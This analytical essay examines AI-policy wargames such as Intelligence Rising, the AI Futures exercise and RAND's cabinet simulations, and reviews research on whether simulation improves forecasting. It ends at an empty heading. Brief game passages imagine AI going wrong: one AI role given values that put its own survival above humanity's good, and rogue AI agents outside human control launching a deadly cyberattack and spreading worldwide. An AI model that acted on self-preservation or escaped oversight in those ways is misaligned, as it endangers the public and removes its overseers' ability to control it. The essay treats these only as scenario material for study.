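| One round stands for | Two years | A few months | One meeting |
| What decides the consequences | Facilitator, scores and dice | Facilitator and dice | A script written in advance |
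| Runs | 43 in the main study | More than 30 | 10 in two reports |

The game *Intelligence Rising* has several versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped develop it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the online version. Four teams play two governments, normally the United States and China, and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances make others possible. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then decides what happened, using each team's scores for soft power, military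 power, cyber power and budget.

Dice rolls determine much of the rest. A roll adjusted for events in the game decides the US presidential election every two turns, which represent four years. A team that develops the most advanced AI on the tree rolls to find out whether that AI is safe.

The player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, asks people to embody "USA, China, Tencent or Alphabet" as their character, and two or three people usually share each one. The game therefore simulates organisations and cannot test whether a player understands a particular chief executive.

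Players in the AI Futures exercise take the roles of individuals, including the president and the chief executive of the leading AI company, according to the team's recruitment post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. The post also proposes an online version in which language models could play the other characters. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls sitting opposite a president and a chief of staff, beside one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

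In both of these games, the facilitator has to invent consequences quickly. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player compares a shorter game with the AI Futures one and wishes for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies. The player felt limited in both games by how little time the game master had to make each ruling.

RAND's exercises need far fewer rulings, because the players' choices do not change the story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the heads of the main departments, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The second round is set a week later. Whatever the players recommended in the first round, they now learn that AI agents outside anyone's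 control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

### What thirty minutes leaves out

Each of Adler's half-hour rounds stood for a few months. If a round covers three months, one minute of play covers three days, so OpenAI's five-day board crisis would last less than two minutes. A player would have time to announce Altman's dismissal and perhaps hear one objection. The facilitator would have to summarize the staff's revolt and the directors' change of mind in a sentence, or leave them out.

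Exercises simplify courts and legislatures in the same way. When a US team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may call for a dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The roll can block the attempt, but real litigation can also last for months, produce contradictory rulings or end in a settlement. A leader who expects this may never try to nationalise the company.

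Intelligence Rising allows only two policy actions per turn, which makes attention scarce, as the designers intended. But a turn lasts two years, long enough for a real government to restrict chip exports, fund research, pass a safety law and negotiate with several allies, so the limit makes governments look less capable than they are.

The distortion is smaller for the president than for the government, because a real president may spend only a few hours on AI in three months. But the player lacks the work other people would have done between those hours. Officials would have rejected some options and found legal problems with others, leaving the president a few prepared courses of action to choose from.

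Time compression probably distorts negotiations more than anything else in these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the American and Chinese teams often tried to reach an agreement in the last part of a game and usually failed. They conclude that the best chance of a good outcome comes from building trust over years and then signing treaties with strict verification. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, so players' failure to agree within one session shows only that such treaties are hard to negotiate that quickly.

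Players also know roughly when the game will end, so a team that breaks a treaty on the final turn will not face sanctions, prosecutions or voters. Intelligence Rising also has formal victory conditions, and its facilitators call it implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is another's loss. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitators secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Real governments cheat too, but knowing when the game will end could explain much of the cheating in these games. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear game suggests how strong this influence can be.

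### Forty-three games and three facilitators

The study of Intelligence Rising covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI, and had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38. Of these, 19 were for students or people on courses, seven for think tanks and charities, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for groups classed as "other". Of all 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight online.

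At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this made the play more realistic. It probably helped with technical matters, such as what a stolen model would be worth, but it is less clear that it helped with political ones. People who chose to work on AI risk may give it more weight than a president who is also dealing with inflation and a war. The comparisons of elites with other people suggest that such differences matter most on familiar subjects.

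The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. The facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing each game after it ended, but there are forms for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms that facilitator had completed. The three facilitators then separately listed what they had noticed and worked together to sort their notes into groups.

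This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it produces few numbers. The study mostly reports that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few games". Even a count from the forms would be imprecise. If six of the 17 recorded games had included a war, the true share could easily be between 17% and 59%. That range also assumes that facilitators were no more likely to write up dramatic games than dull ones.

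The facilitators also designed the game, decided the outcome of every move and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions, and that their observations are not independent because they regularly compared notes. If three of them agree that governments react slowly, they may have got that idea from the players, from one another or from their own rules.

The rules explain some findings almost completely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed their game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. It is no surprise, then, that companies usually raced ahead. They also report that nationalising a company is easier in China than in the West, but the rules required the American team to pass extra checks to do it. A moderator's ruling can have a similar effect. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence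 Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team stopped all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players made the simulated decision to ban exports, but the link between the ban and an invasion was the moderator's theory.

The rules don't explain as easily why no team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because it might be unsafe. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered that option to the team about to release it, and many of the players knew a lot about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the same game. Like the behaviour of Armstrong's Panalba boards, this suggests that a company role can override a player's own opinions. But the players also wanted to win, they had reached the end of a long session, and an unsafe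 roll would harm no real people.

Teams sometimes paused before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and the facilitators found that this often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution may be less realistic.

### Confidence in a role

Players from Europe and the United States were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that this made the Western portrayals more accurate, and write that confidence may be unrelated to accuracy. Nobody measured the players' confidence or their accuracy. The players also grew more confident in their roles and learned more about AI over the four years, so later games may have seemed more realistic to the facilitators without being more realistic.

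The facilitators also noticed that even Americans struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The election roll could require this halfway through an afternoon. A player who had spent two turns building a Democratic president's alliances then had to decide which of them a Republican would abandon. The difficulty might come from attachment to the earlier plan or from the player's own politics. Organisers could test this by giving the new president to a different player, preferably one who had voted for that party.

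This finding is a reason for caution about how the Chinese team played. Americans see both parties in the news every day and still struggled, whereas few of these players probably knew much about how China's leadership makes decisions. Yet some of the study's boldest observations are about China. In the games, the Chinese government acted fairly rationally and consistently, and it took AI safety at least as seriously as the American government did and more seriously than the companies did. The facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of the idea of China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states.

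They may be right about China, but the games are very weak evidence for it. A mostly Western group may have imagined the Chinese government as more orderly than it is because they knew less about its internal quarrels. The American team also had to deal with elections, Congress and a split between parties, while none of the rules described in the study gives the Chinese team comparable trouble at home.

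### RAND's simulated cabinet meetings

RAND had better access to people who have done the job. Of the 50 players in the four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, seven were current or former senior decision makers, whom RAND calls principals, and ten were current or former government staff. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND pooled the sessions to look for common concerns, but comparing those two would also be a small test of whether analysts can stand in for officials.

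These meetings can represent the stage at which advisers turn confusing information into a recommendation. The other two formats mostly skip this stage because their players control a whole government and can simply announce what it does. A player in a faster game could order a shutdown of vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems and roll a die for the result. RAND's players wanted to do this too, but kept finding obstacles. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off, and a shutdown would require help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign.

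The meetings also showed that recommendations depend heavily on what advisers believe has happened. If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the government could do both. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the intelligence report before predicting the president's response. Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

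*Infinite Potential*, a companion report with the same main title (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes a similar pattern in six runs of another scenario. China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This pattern is useful to anyone who knows which belief the real president holds. It does not prove that changing a president's belief would change the decision, because RAND did not assign the beliefs, and a cautious temperament could explain both the worry about humanity and the willingness to compromise.

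RAND has used the same method with serving officials in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. That delay cannot occur in a game where players are told at the start that there is a crisis. The officials also recognised that acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had made a mistake, a motive that a player with no political career might easily overlook.

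Compressed time is also less of a problem, since a two-hour session represents two meetings instead of several years. But the committee only advises, and no one plays the president, who has to choose. Nobody plays China or the AI company either, so the players face no opponent who could surprise them. Green and Armstrong found that most of role-play's advantage came from that kind of interaction. RAND also asks for only "light roleplay" and tells players they need not copy anyone who has held the post. This suits the exercise's purpose, which is to find out what information, equipment and plans a government would wish it had, but it makes the meetings a poor guide to how a particular defence secretary would argue.

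### Six storylines and the events of 2025 and 2026

The study of Intelligence Rising lists twelve groups of recurring events. The table compares five of them, and the related subject of state takeover, with real decisions made after all 43 games had ended. The games gave no probabilities for real events, so the verdicts show only whether real events resembled the storyline.

| In the games | In 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
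|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments formed national blocs | Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models (September 2026), and Beijing proposed controls on AI exports (October 2026). But Washington also reopened chip sales to China (July and December 2025), and the Pentagon penalised Anthropic (2026) | Part match, part mismatch |
| States and companies stole models and research | A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China (January 2026) | Match for secrets, untested for whole models |
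| Governments acted slowly and after the event | President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order (January 2025), then signed a voluntary accord with AI companies (September 2026) | Mostly a match |
| Companies neglected safety as the race tightened | Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause (February 2026), but held back a powerful model (April 2026) | Part match, part mismatch |
| The state took over AI companies or became their partner | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel (August 2025) and threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation (February 2026), but took over no leading AI developer | Untested |
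| China used force over Taiwan, often to get its chip factories | China rehearsed a blockade (December 2025) but did not invade | Untested |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the real event that most closely matches the games, but also the one that most clearly differs from them. Tension between Washington and American technology companies over autonomous weapons recurred in the games. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the companies agreed to develop such weapons in quite a few games in return for resources or favourable policy, and sometimes refused. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that in the real dispute Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions.

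In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic cooperate. It then designated the company a risk to its supply chain, a label associated with foreign adversaries. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the conflicting rulings that resulted. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. These events looked nothing like a bargain within a national bloc. No government in the twelve storylines treats one of its own leading AI companies as a security threat. The games had the conditions for such a conflict, since American companies often deceived their government, but the usual result was an uneasy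 partnership.

The US government has also allowed chip sales between the blocs. It stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and said in December that it would allow sales of a more powerful chip. The American team in the Paris exercise had banned all such exports within an hour. Players face no lobbying from a chip company that wants to sell to its largest foreign market, and they have no trade negotiation in which the chips might be useful for bargaining.

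Theft was among the most common events in the games, and included hacking, secret projects and bribes to employees of Western companies. The Google engineer's conviction fits the last of these, but prosecutors had charged him in March 2024, so players in the later games could have read about the case. A bigger dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) covers American accusations that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. Distillation may break a company's terms of use, but it does not require stealing the weights. A successful theft of weights might also stay secret for years, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. The AI Futures exercise can't be used to predict theft, because it assumes the theft before play begins.

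Slow government is the best match in the table, although the designers built it into the game. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026), dates from 29 September 2026, more than five months after Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

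The auditors are one detail that doesn't match the games, because teams rarely gave priority to audits. The European Union is another exception. It passed its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the law has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. Intelligence Rising had no European team. Its designers tried extra teams in early versions but dropped them because governments without direct control over AI developers seldom affected the outcome.

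The facilitators also found that an election that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican usually disrupted earlier agreements. This matches what happened when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the revocation, so a forecaster could have predicted it just by reading the platform.

Anthropic's safety record supports two opposite conclusions. The company had promised to pause development if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026 and that critics cited this decision in a public statement that November. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Players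 running AI companies had behaved much the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them trying to avoid being the only ones paying for safety and asking governments to organise or share the cost.

Two months later, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. No team in the games had done this at the final step. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. The comparison with the games is imperfect, because Mythos Preview was not the all-transforming AI at the end of the game's technology tree. But the facilitators had asked teams whether to release or delay, and Anthropic chose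 a limited release instead.

The games placed nationalisation near the end of the race, so its absence by December 2026 proves little. American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, and the real government threatened to use it but chose a different measure. So far, ownership has mostly moved towards stock-market investors rather than the state. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had done so in Hong Kong that January.

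The verdict for Taiwan has to be "untested" because two years without an invasion are only weak evidence for or against the games. China invaded in around a third of the most recent games, mainly to take the chip factories. As a rough calculation, suppose that a game covers ten years and that a third is the true chance of an invasion in that time. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 4% a year, and the chance of two years without an invasion is 92%. If the games were wrong and there was no risk, that chance would be 100%.

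The matches are also less impressive than they look in the table. Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide their twelve groups into 25 trends, and anyone who picks six subjects after the events can find some resemblance. They also say that experts in international relations would expect many of the trends. A well-informed person in July 2024 who had never seen the game could have predicted espionage, rivalry between the United States and China, and voluntary safety rules. To test whether playing improves predictions, organisers could ask players at the end of a session to estimate the odds of a few real decisions being made by a fixed date, then compare their answers with those of similar people who had not played.

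### The companies nobody played

The designers of Intelligence Rising settled its main features in 2019 and 2020, when the largest technology companies seemed likely to lead the race. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had no team in the game, and they assumed that the partnership would last. The facilitators could introduce outside start-ups as shocks, but the start-ups played no part in the longer story.

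Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that small companies turned out to lead the most innovative work, and that the game missed Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI and his efforts to raise trillions of dollars. The game included a surge in popular AI products but not ChatGPT specifically, and it did not include the rise of companies such as Mistral that let anyone download their models. A better player in the Microsoft seat would not have helped, because OpenAI's board crisis showed that Microsoft could neither prevent Altman's dismissal nor decide on its own who would run OpenAI.

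The game's assumptions about technology were more accurate, partly by accident. Its designers made AI advance faster than they expected so that players would take rapid change seriously and the world's politics would still look familiar at the end. The faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates. A game can therefore roughly match how technology develops without correctly predicting who ends up in charge of it.

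Anthropic is a more recent example. Its founders started it in 2021, after the study's games were designed, and no team played it. Yet by 2026 it was the company that the Pentagon penalised, that abandoned its promises to pause and that held back a dangerous model. A team playing Alphabet might have made similar choices under similar pressure. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI with unusually strong views about safety, which probably affected its refusal to give way to the Pentagon and its handling of the model. Someone designing a game in 2020 could not have written that role. The AI Futures exercise has a role for the head of the leading company without naming the company, so its designers don't have to guess which company will lead, but the player still has to guess what kind of person will be running it.

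## What simulation does to players' learning and judgement

A game that forecasts badly can still improve how its players think about its subject, and players often say that it does. The player who felt limited by hurried rulings in two AI games thought the shorter one, which took an hour and a half, had "maybe" taught as much as the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. If so, an organiser could run four short games in the time of one long one, and the players would see four different stories. But nobody measured what this player knew before or after either game, and the second game probably covered some of the same material as the first.

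### Cheap simulators and expensive ones

Some of the best evidence on whether realism helps people learn comes from medicine, where simulators can cost close to six figures and schools can test what students do afterwards. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies comparing high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulators. Learners practised listening to the heart and lungs, performing surgical techniques, or managing emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator consistently improved performance compared with no training. High-fidelity simulators were better by only 1% to 2% on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference.

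Most other research had compared an expensive simulator with no training, which can show that practice helps but not whether realism does. Twelve years later, according to Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning*, researchers had still not fully closed this gap in the evidence. The article also cites a pilot in which students found 360-degree video motivating but did no better in their exams. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* similarly found that greater fidelity does not always help people apply their skills on the job.

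One explanation is that the word "fidelity" covers two things. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends that medical educators drop the word and distinguish physical resemblance from functional task alignment, which is the degree to which the learner has to do what the real task requires. A rubber tube looks nothing like a patient, but a student stitching it makes many of the movements she will need in surgery. In the data-centre game, a lawyer who objects to the seizure order would add functional alignment and cost much less than a replica of the president's crisis room, which would add physical resemblance.

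Judgement about a president may not improve with practice in the way a medical skill does. A student who names the fault behind a recorded heart murmur can find out within seconds whether she was right, because her teacher knows the diagnosis. She can repeat the exercise fifty times in an afternoon, and the next patient's murmur will sound much the same. A player who expects the president to seize the data centres finds out only what happened in the game, and the real decision may come years later, in different circumstances, or never.

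Practice with wrong feedback can also teach players something false. In the Paris exercise, the moderator ruled that a ban on chip exports had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players may have left believing this, and they had no way to check it within the game.

The designer of a medical simulator can also watch surgeons at work to see which parts of the task matter. The designer of a game about a president handling a rogue AI system has too few real cases to know what can safely be left out. The medical studies therefore support spending less on screens and props, but they give little support for leaving out advisers, courts or time to think.

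### How imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Simulation can also make people's judgement worse. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American election before it took place. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory, although neither group had learned anything new about the campaign. In the second, imagining a good or a bad season for a college football team had a similar effect on predictions about the team.

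Earlier researchers had asked people to explain why an event might happen, which could have given them new reasons to expect it. Carroll argued that imagining the event was enough to make it seem more likely, because people judge likelihood partly by how easily something comes to mind (the availability heuristic). Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In research Gregory and colleagues published in 1982, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

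Carroll's students only pictured an election result, whereas a player in a crisis game may spend hours playing through a scenario, defending her choices to other people and seeing the consequences. That might strengthen the effect, or the game's obvious artificiality might weaken it.

Scenario consultants offer to cure overconfidence by helping clients imagine a wider range of futures. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the long study of political experts' forecasts, tested something closer to such a planning exercise. The economist Bryan Caplan explains on Econlib (2006) that Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The Canadian scenarios combined election results, a Quebec referendum, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony.

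Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards they added up to 158% on average. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the total was 209% among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The exercise also led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and Caplan notes that it most affected foxes who specialised in the subject. Organisers would most like to invite such knowledgeable, open-minded people. The hedgehogs, who needed new ideas more, mostly dismissed the scenarios.

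To see how the error arises, suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that the real president will seize a company's data centres if an AI system escapes. She then takes part in an exercise that explores three routes to a seizure: hospital computers fail, the company refuses to admit inspectors, or a copy of the system turns up abroad. A route counts only if its event happens before the other two, so the routes do not overlap, and the adviser can think of no others.

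| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | Scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital computers fail, and the president seizes | 8% | 18% | 15% |
| The company turns inspectors away, and the president seizes | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| A copy turns up abroad, and the president seizes | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| No seizure | 80% | 78% | 65% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **120%** | **100%** |

The original 8% for the hospital route was a 20% chance that the hospital computers would fail first, multiplied by a 40% chance that the president would then seize the data centres. The exercise assumed the failure and spent an hour on what came next. To justify 18%, the adviser would have to believe that the chance of the failure was 45%, and the exercise provided no evidence of that.

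Scaling the figures to add up to 100% makes them consistent but does not restore the original forecast. The adviser's estimate of the chance of a seizure has risen from 20% to 35%, although the adviser has learned nothing about the president. Something similar seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes. Collins reports that when they adjusted their probabilities to add up to one, they did not return to their earlier estimates, and their forecasts became no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

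### Scenarios in a forecasting tournament

A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year they randomly assigned nearly 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes.

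The scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

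The table averages the scores of people who worked alone, people who could see how others had forecast, and people who worked in teams. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, scenario training was significantly better than no training, and probability training was significantly better than scenario training. Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, perhaps because considering more possibilities helps most when there is little news to go on. Probability training kept its advantage to the end. In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

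Tetlock was one of the researchers, and these forecasters probably avoided the trouble his experts had because the scenario module taught them not to overpredict change or give probabilities that added up to more than one. Scenarios can improve forecasts a little when organisers also teach people to handle probabilities.

The adviser's error would slightly more than cancel the first-week improvement from scenario training. If her original forecast of 20% was right, she could expect an average score of 0.32 with it. With her forecast of 35% after the exercise, she could expect 0.365, which is worse by 0.045.

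Working in teams also improved accuracy. In the second year, untrained people averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question when they worked alone and 0.38 when they worked in teams. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, as people do in a tabletop exercise. An exercise might therefore improve its players' forecasts even if the roles and the story contributed nothing. To test this, an organiser would have to compare the players with a group who discussed the same briefing for the same length of time without playing.

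### Measuring players before and after

In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 college students either to play *Defcon*, a computer game in which the player fights a nuclear war, or to read an article. Before and after the activity, both groups rated their agreement with twelve statements about nuclear weapons, power and war.

After the players fought a nuclear war on a screen, their average agreement that there would be a real one within ten years fell slightly, from 2.88 to 2.76, although Carroll's results would suggest a rise. The readers' average rose from 2.92 to 3.15. The article may have given its readers arguments that the game did not, or the game may have been too abstract to seem like a possible future. Simulation therefore risks inflating people's estimates of probability, but does not always do so. The players became slightly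 more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, while the readers became less pessimistic.

Across all twelve statements, the readers' total score rose by 3.8 points and the players' by 2.9, so the game did not change attitudes more than the article did. Waddington and colleagues report the difference as significant, with a 3% probability of arising by chance, but the test statistic they give corresponds to about 16%, which is too high to rule out chance.

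Interviews with 20 other players suggested a stronger reaction. Many connected the game with the real world and said it worried them, and several were disturbed by how detached they felt from the deaths on the map. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have prompted some of this reflection. Neither the ratings nor the interviews can show whether players' beliefs became more accurate, because nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear war.

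Games can teach course material that has right answers. At the US Naval War College, officers in classes that played a wargame of the Battle of Leyte Gulf learned more about planning campaigns than officers in classes without it. But instructors chose whether to use the game, so differences between them may explain part of the gain. Learning to plan a campaign also doesn't necessarily make officers better at predicting what a foreign admiral will do.

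The players who most resembled real decision makers, including diplomats, military officers and academics, took part in nine crisis games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1958 and 1964. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) received answers from 82 of the 148 participants. About 70% said they had learned something. Among those who answered a question about a future crisis like the one in the game, 77% thought a decision maker who had played would see more options, and only 4% thought they would see fewer. But the survey concluded that games mostly made people more aware of what they already knew.

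The players rated gaming highest for training officers and diplomats and for teaching university students, at 4.3 out of 6 each. Among its uses in research and policy planning, they rated finding unanticipated options highest, at 4.2. Working out how other countries would react got one of the lowest ratings, 3.4. The ratings may depend as much on who the players were as on the games. Academics thought gaming most valuable for teaching, while State Department staff, only five of whom answered, thought it most valuable for planning policy.

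Barringer and Whaley also tried to check these opinions, using fourteen questions from the earlier games, such as what the United States would do if war broke out between Israel and Egypt. They compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with everyone else's. They found no significant differences and concluded that playing does not narrow a person's range of choice in a similar crisis.

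The check is too weak to support that conclusion. Between five and fourteen people who had played the relevant game answered each question, so the check could easily miss a large effect. Nobody had asked the same questions before the games. The questions were also about what was most likely, not how many options a person could think of. The lack of a difference is as much evidence that games do not broaden people's thinking as that they do not narrow it. The claim that players see more options afterwards therefore rests on what the players said.

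Some of the answers do suggest that the story of a game may have swayed its players' judgement. In one game, a civil war in Angola set off a chain of conflicts across Africa. All eight players from that game who answered thought this likely in reality, compared with 55% of the other respondents. On a single question, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Barringer and Whaley put the figure at 15%, apparently because they misapplied the test. Across fourteen questions, though, the chance of at least one such gap is about a quarter. By contrast, in another game the United States and the Soviet Union both intervened in Iran, and none of the eight players thought that likely, while 20% of the other respondents did.

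### Debriefing and written probabilities

After a game, players usually hold a debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, to discuss what happened and why. The evidence for debriefs is much stronger than the evidence for the games themselves. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled earlier studies in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or roughly 20% to 25%. At that effect size, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who had none. Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

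The true benefit in a particular setting could be quite different. The Australian university ACU rates the quality of the earlier review as only modest, because its studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. It rates the later review lower still, partly because tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had mixed results.

Debriefs are common in the army, medicine and aviation, where someone can often tell whether the team did well. A pilot can compare what she did in the simulator with what she should have done. After the data-centre game, nobody knows whether the real president would have signed the order, so the debrief can correct a player's misunderstanding of the law but not her prediction. It could even make the prediction worse, because players who spend forty minutes explaining why the seizure was bound to happen will have imagined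 it twice and found reasons to expect it.

A facilitator could instead ask how the story might have ended differently. That should make players less attached to the one ending they saw, but Tetlock's experts considered many endings and judged too many of them likely. Players may also not notice whether a debrief helps them. The study at the Naval War College found no evidence that the officers recognised the debrief's value.

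Written probabilities make such changes visible. Before play, each player could privately estimate the chance of every possible outcome for a few real decisions within a fixed period, so that the estimates for each decision add up to 100%. After the debrief, the players would repeat the exercise without looking at their first answers. If the adviser in the example wrote 20% and then 35%, the facilitator could ask her what she had learned that was true outside the game. Learning about a law she had not known of would be a good reason to change her forecast, but the simulated president's signing of the order would usually be a weak one, especially after a single run.

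This procedure combines the lessons of several experiments, but none tested it on the players of a crisis game. The foxes' results show that making the numbers add up would not be enough. A player who cannot give a reason for changing her estimate should probably go back to her first one.

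## When a rough simulation improves a decision

An official who refuses to simulate a leader still has to assume something about what the leader will do. Suppose her country buys most of its gas from a neighbour whose president is threatening to cut off the supply over a border dispute. Her decision about whether to fill the emergency storage tanks depends on how likely she thinks he is to do it. She already has a mental model of him, which probably consists of a few news reports, a memory of some earlier quarrel and a guess about what she would do in his place.

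Defenders of rough simulation can argue that the model in her head may contain as much mirror-imaging as the crudest role-play, and that her colleagues can't examine it. If two of them play the president and his energy minister for an hour, they have to say what the president wants and fears, and someone can object. But she could get much of this benefit by writing down her assumptions and passing them round. To be worth the extra trouble, a simulation has to give her either a better estimate of what the president will do or an idea that nobody had written down.

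### The argument at RAND

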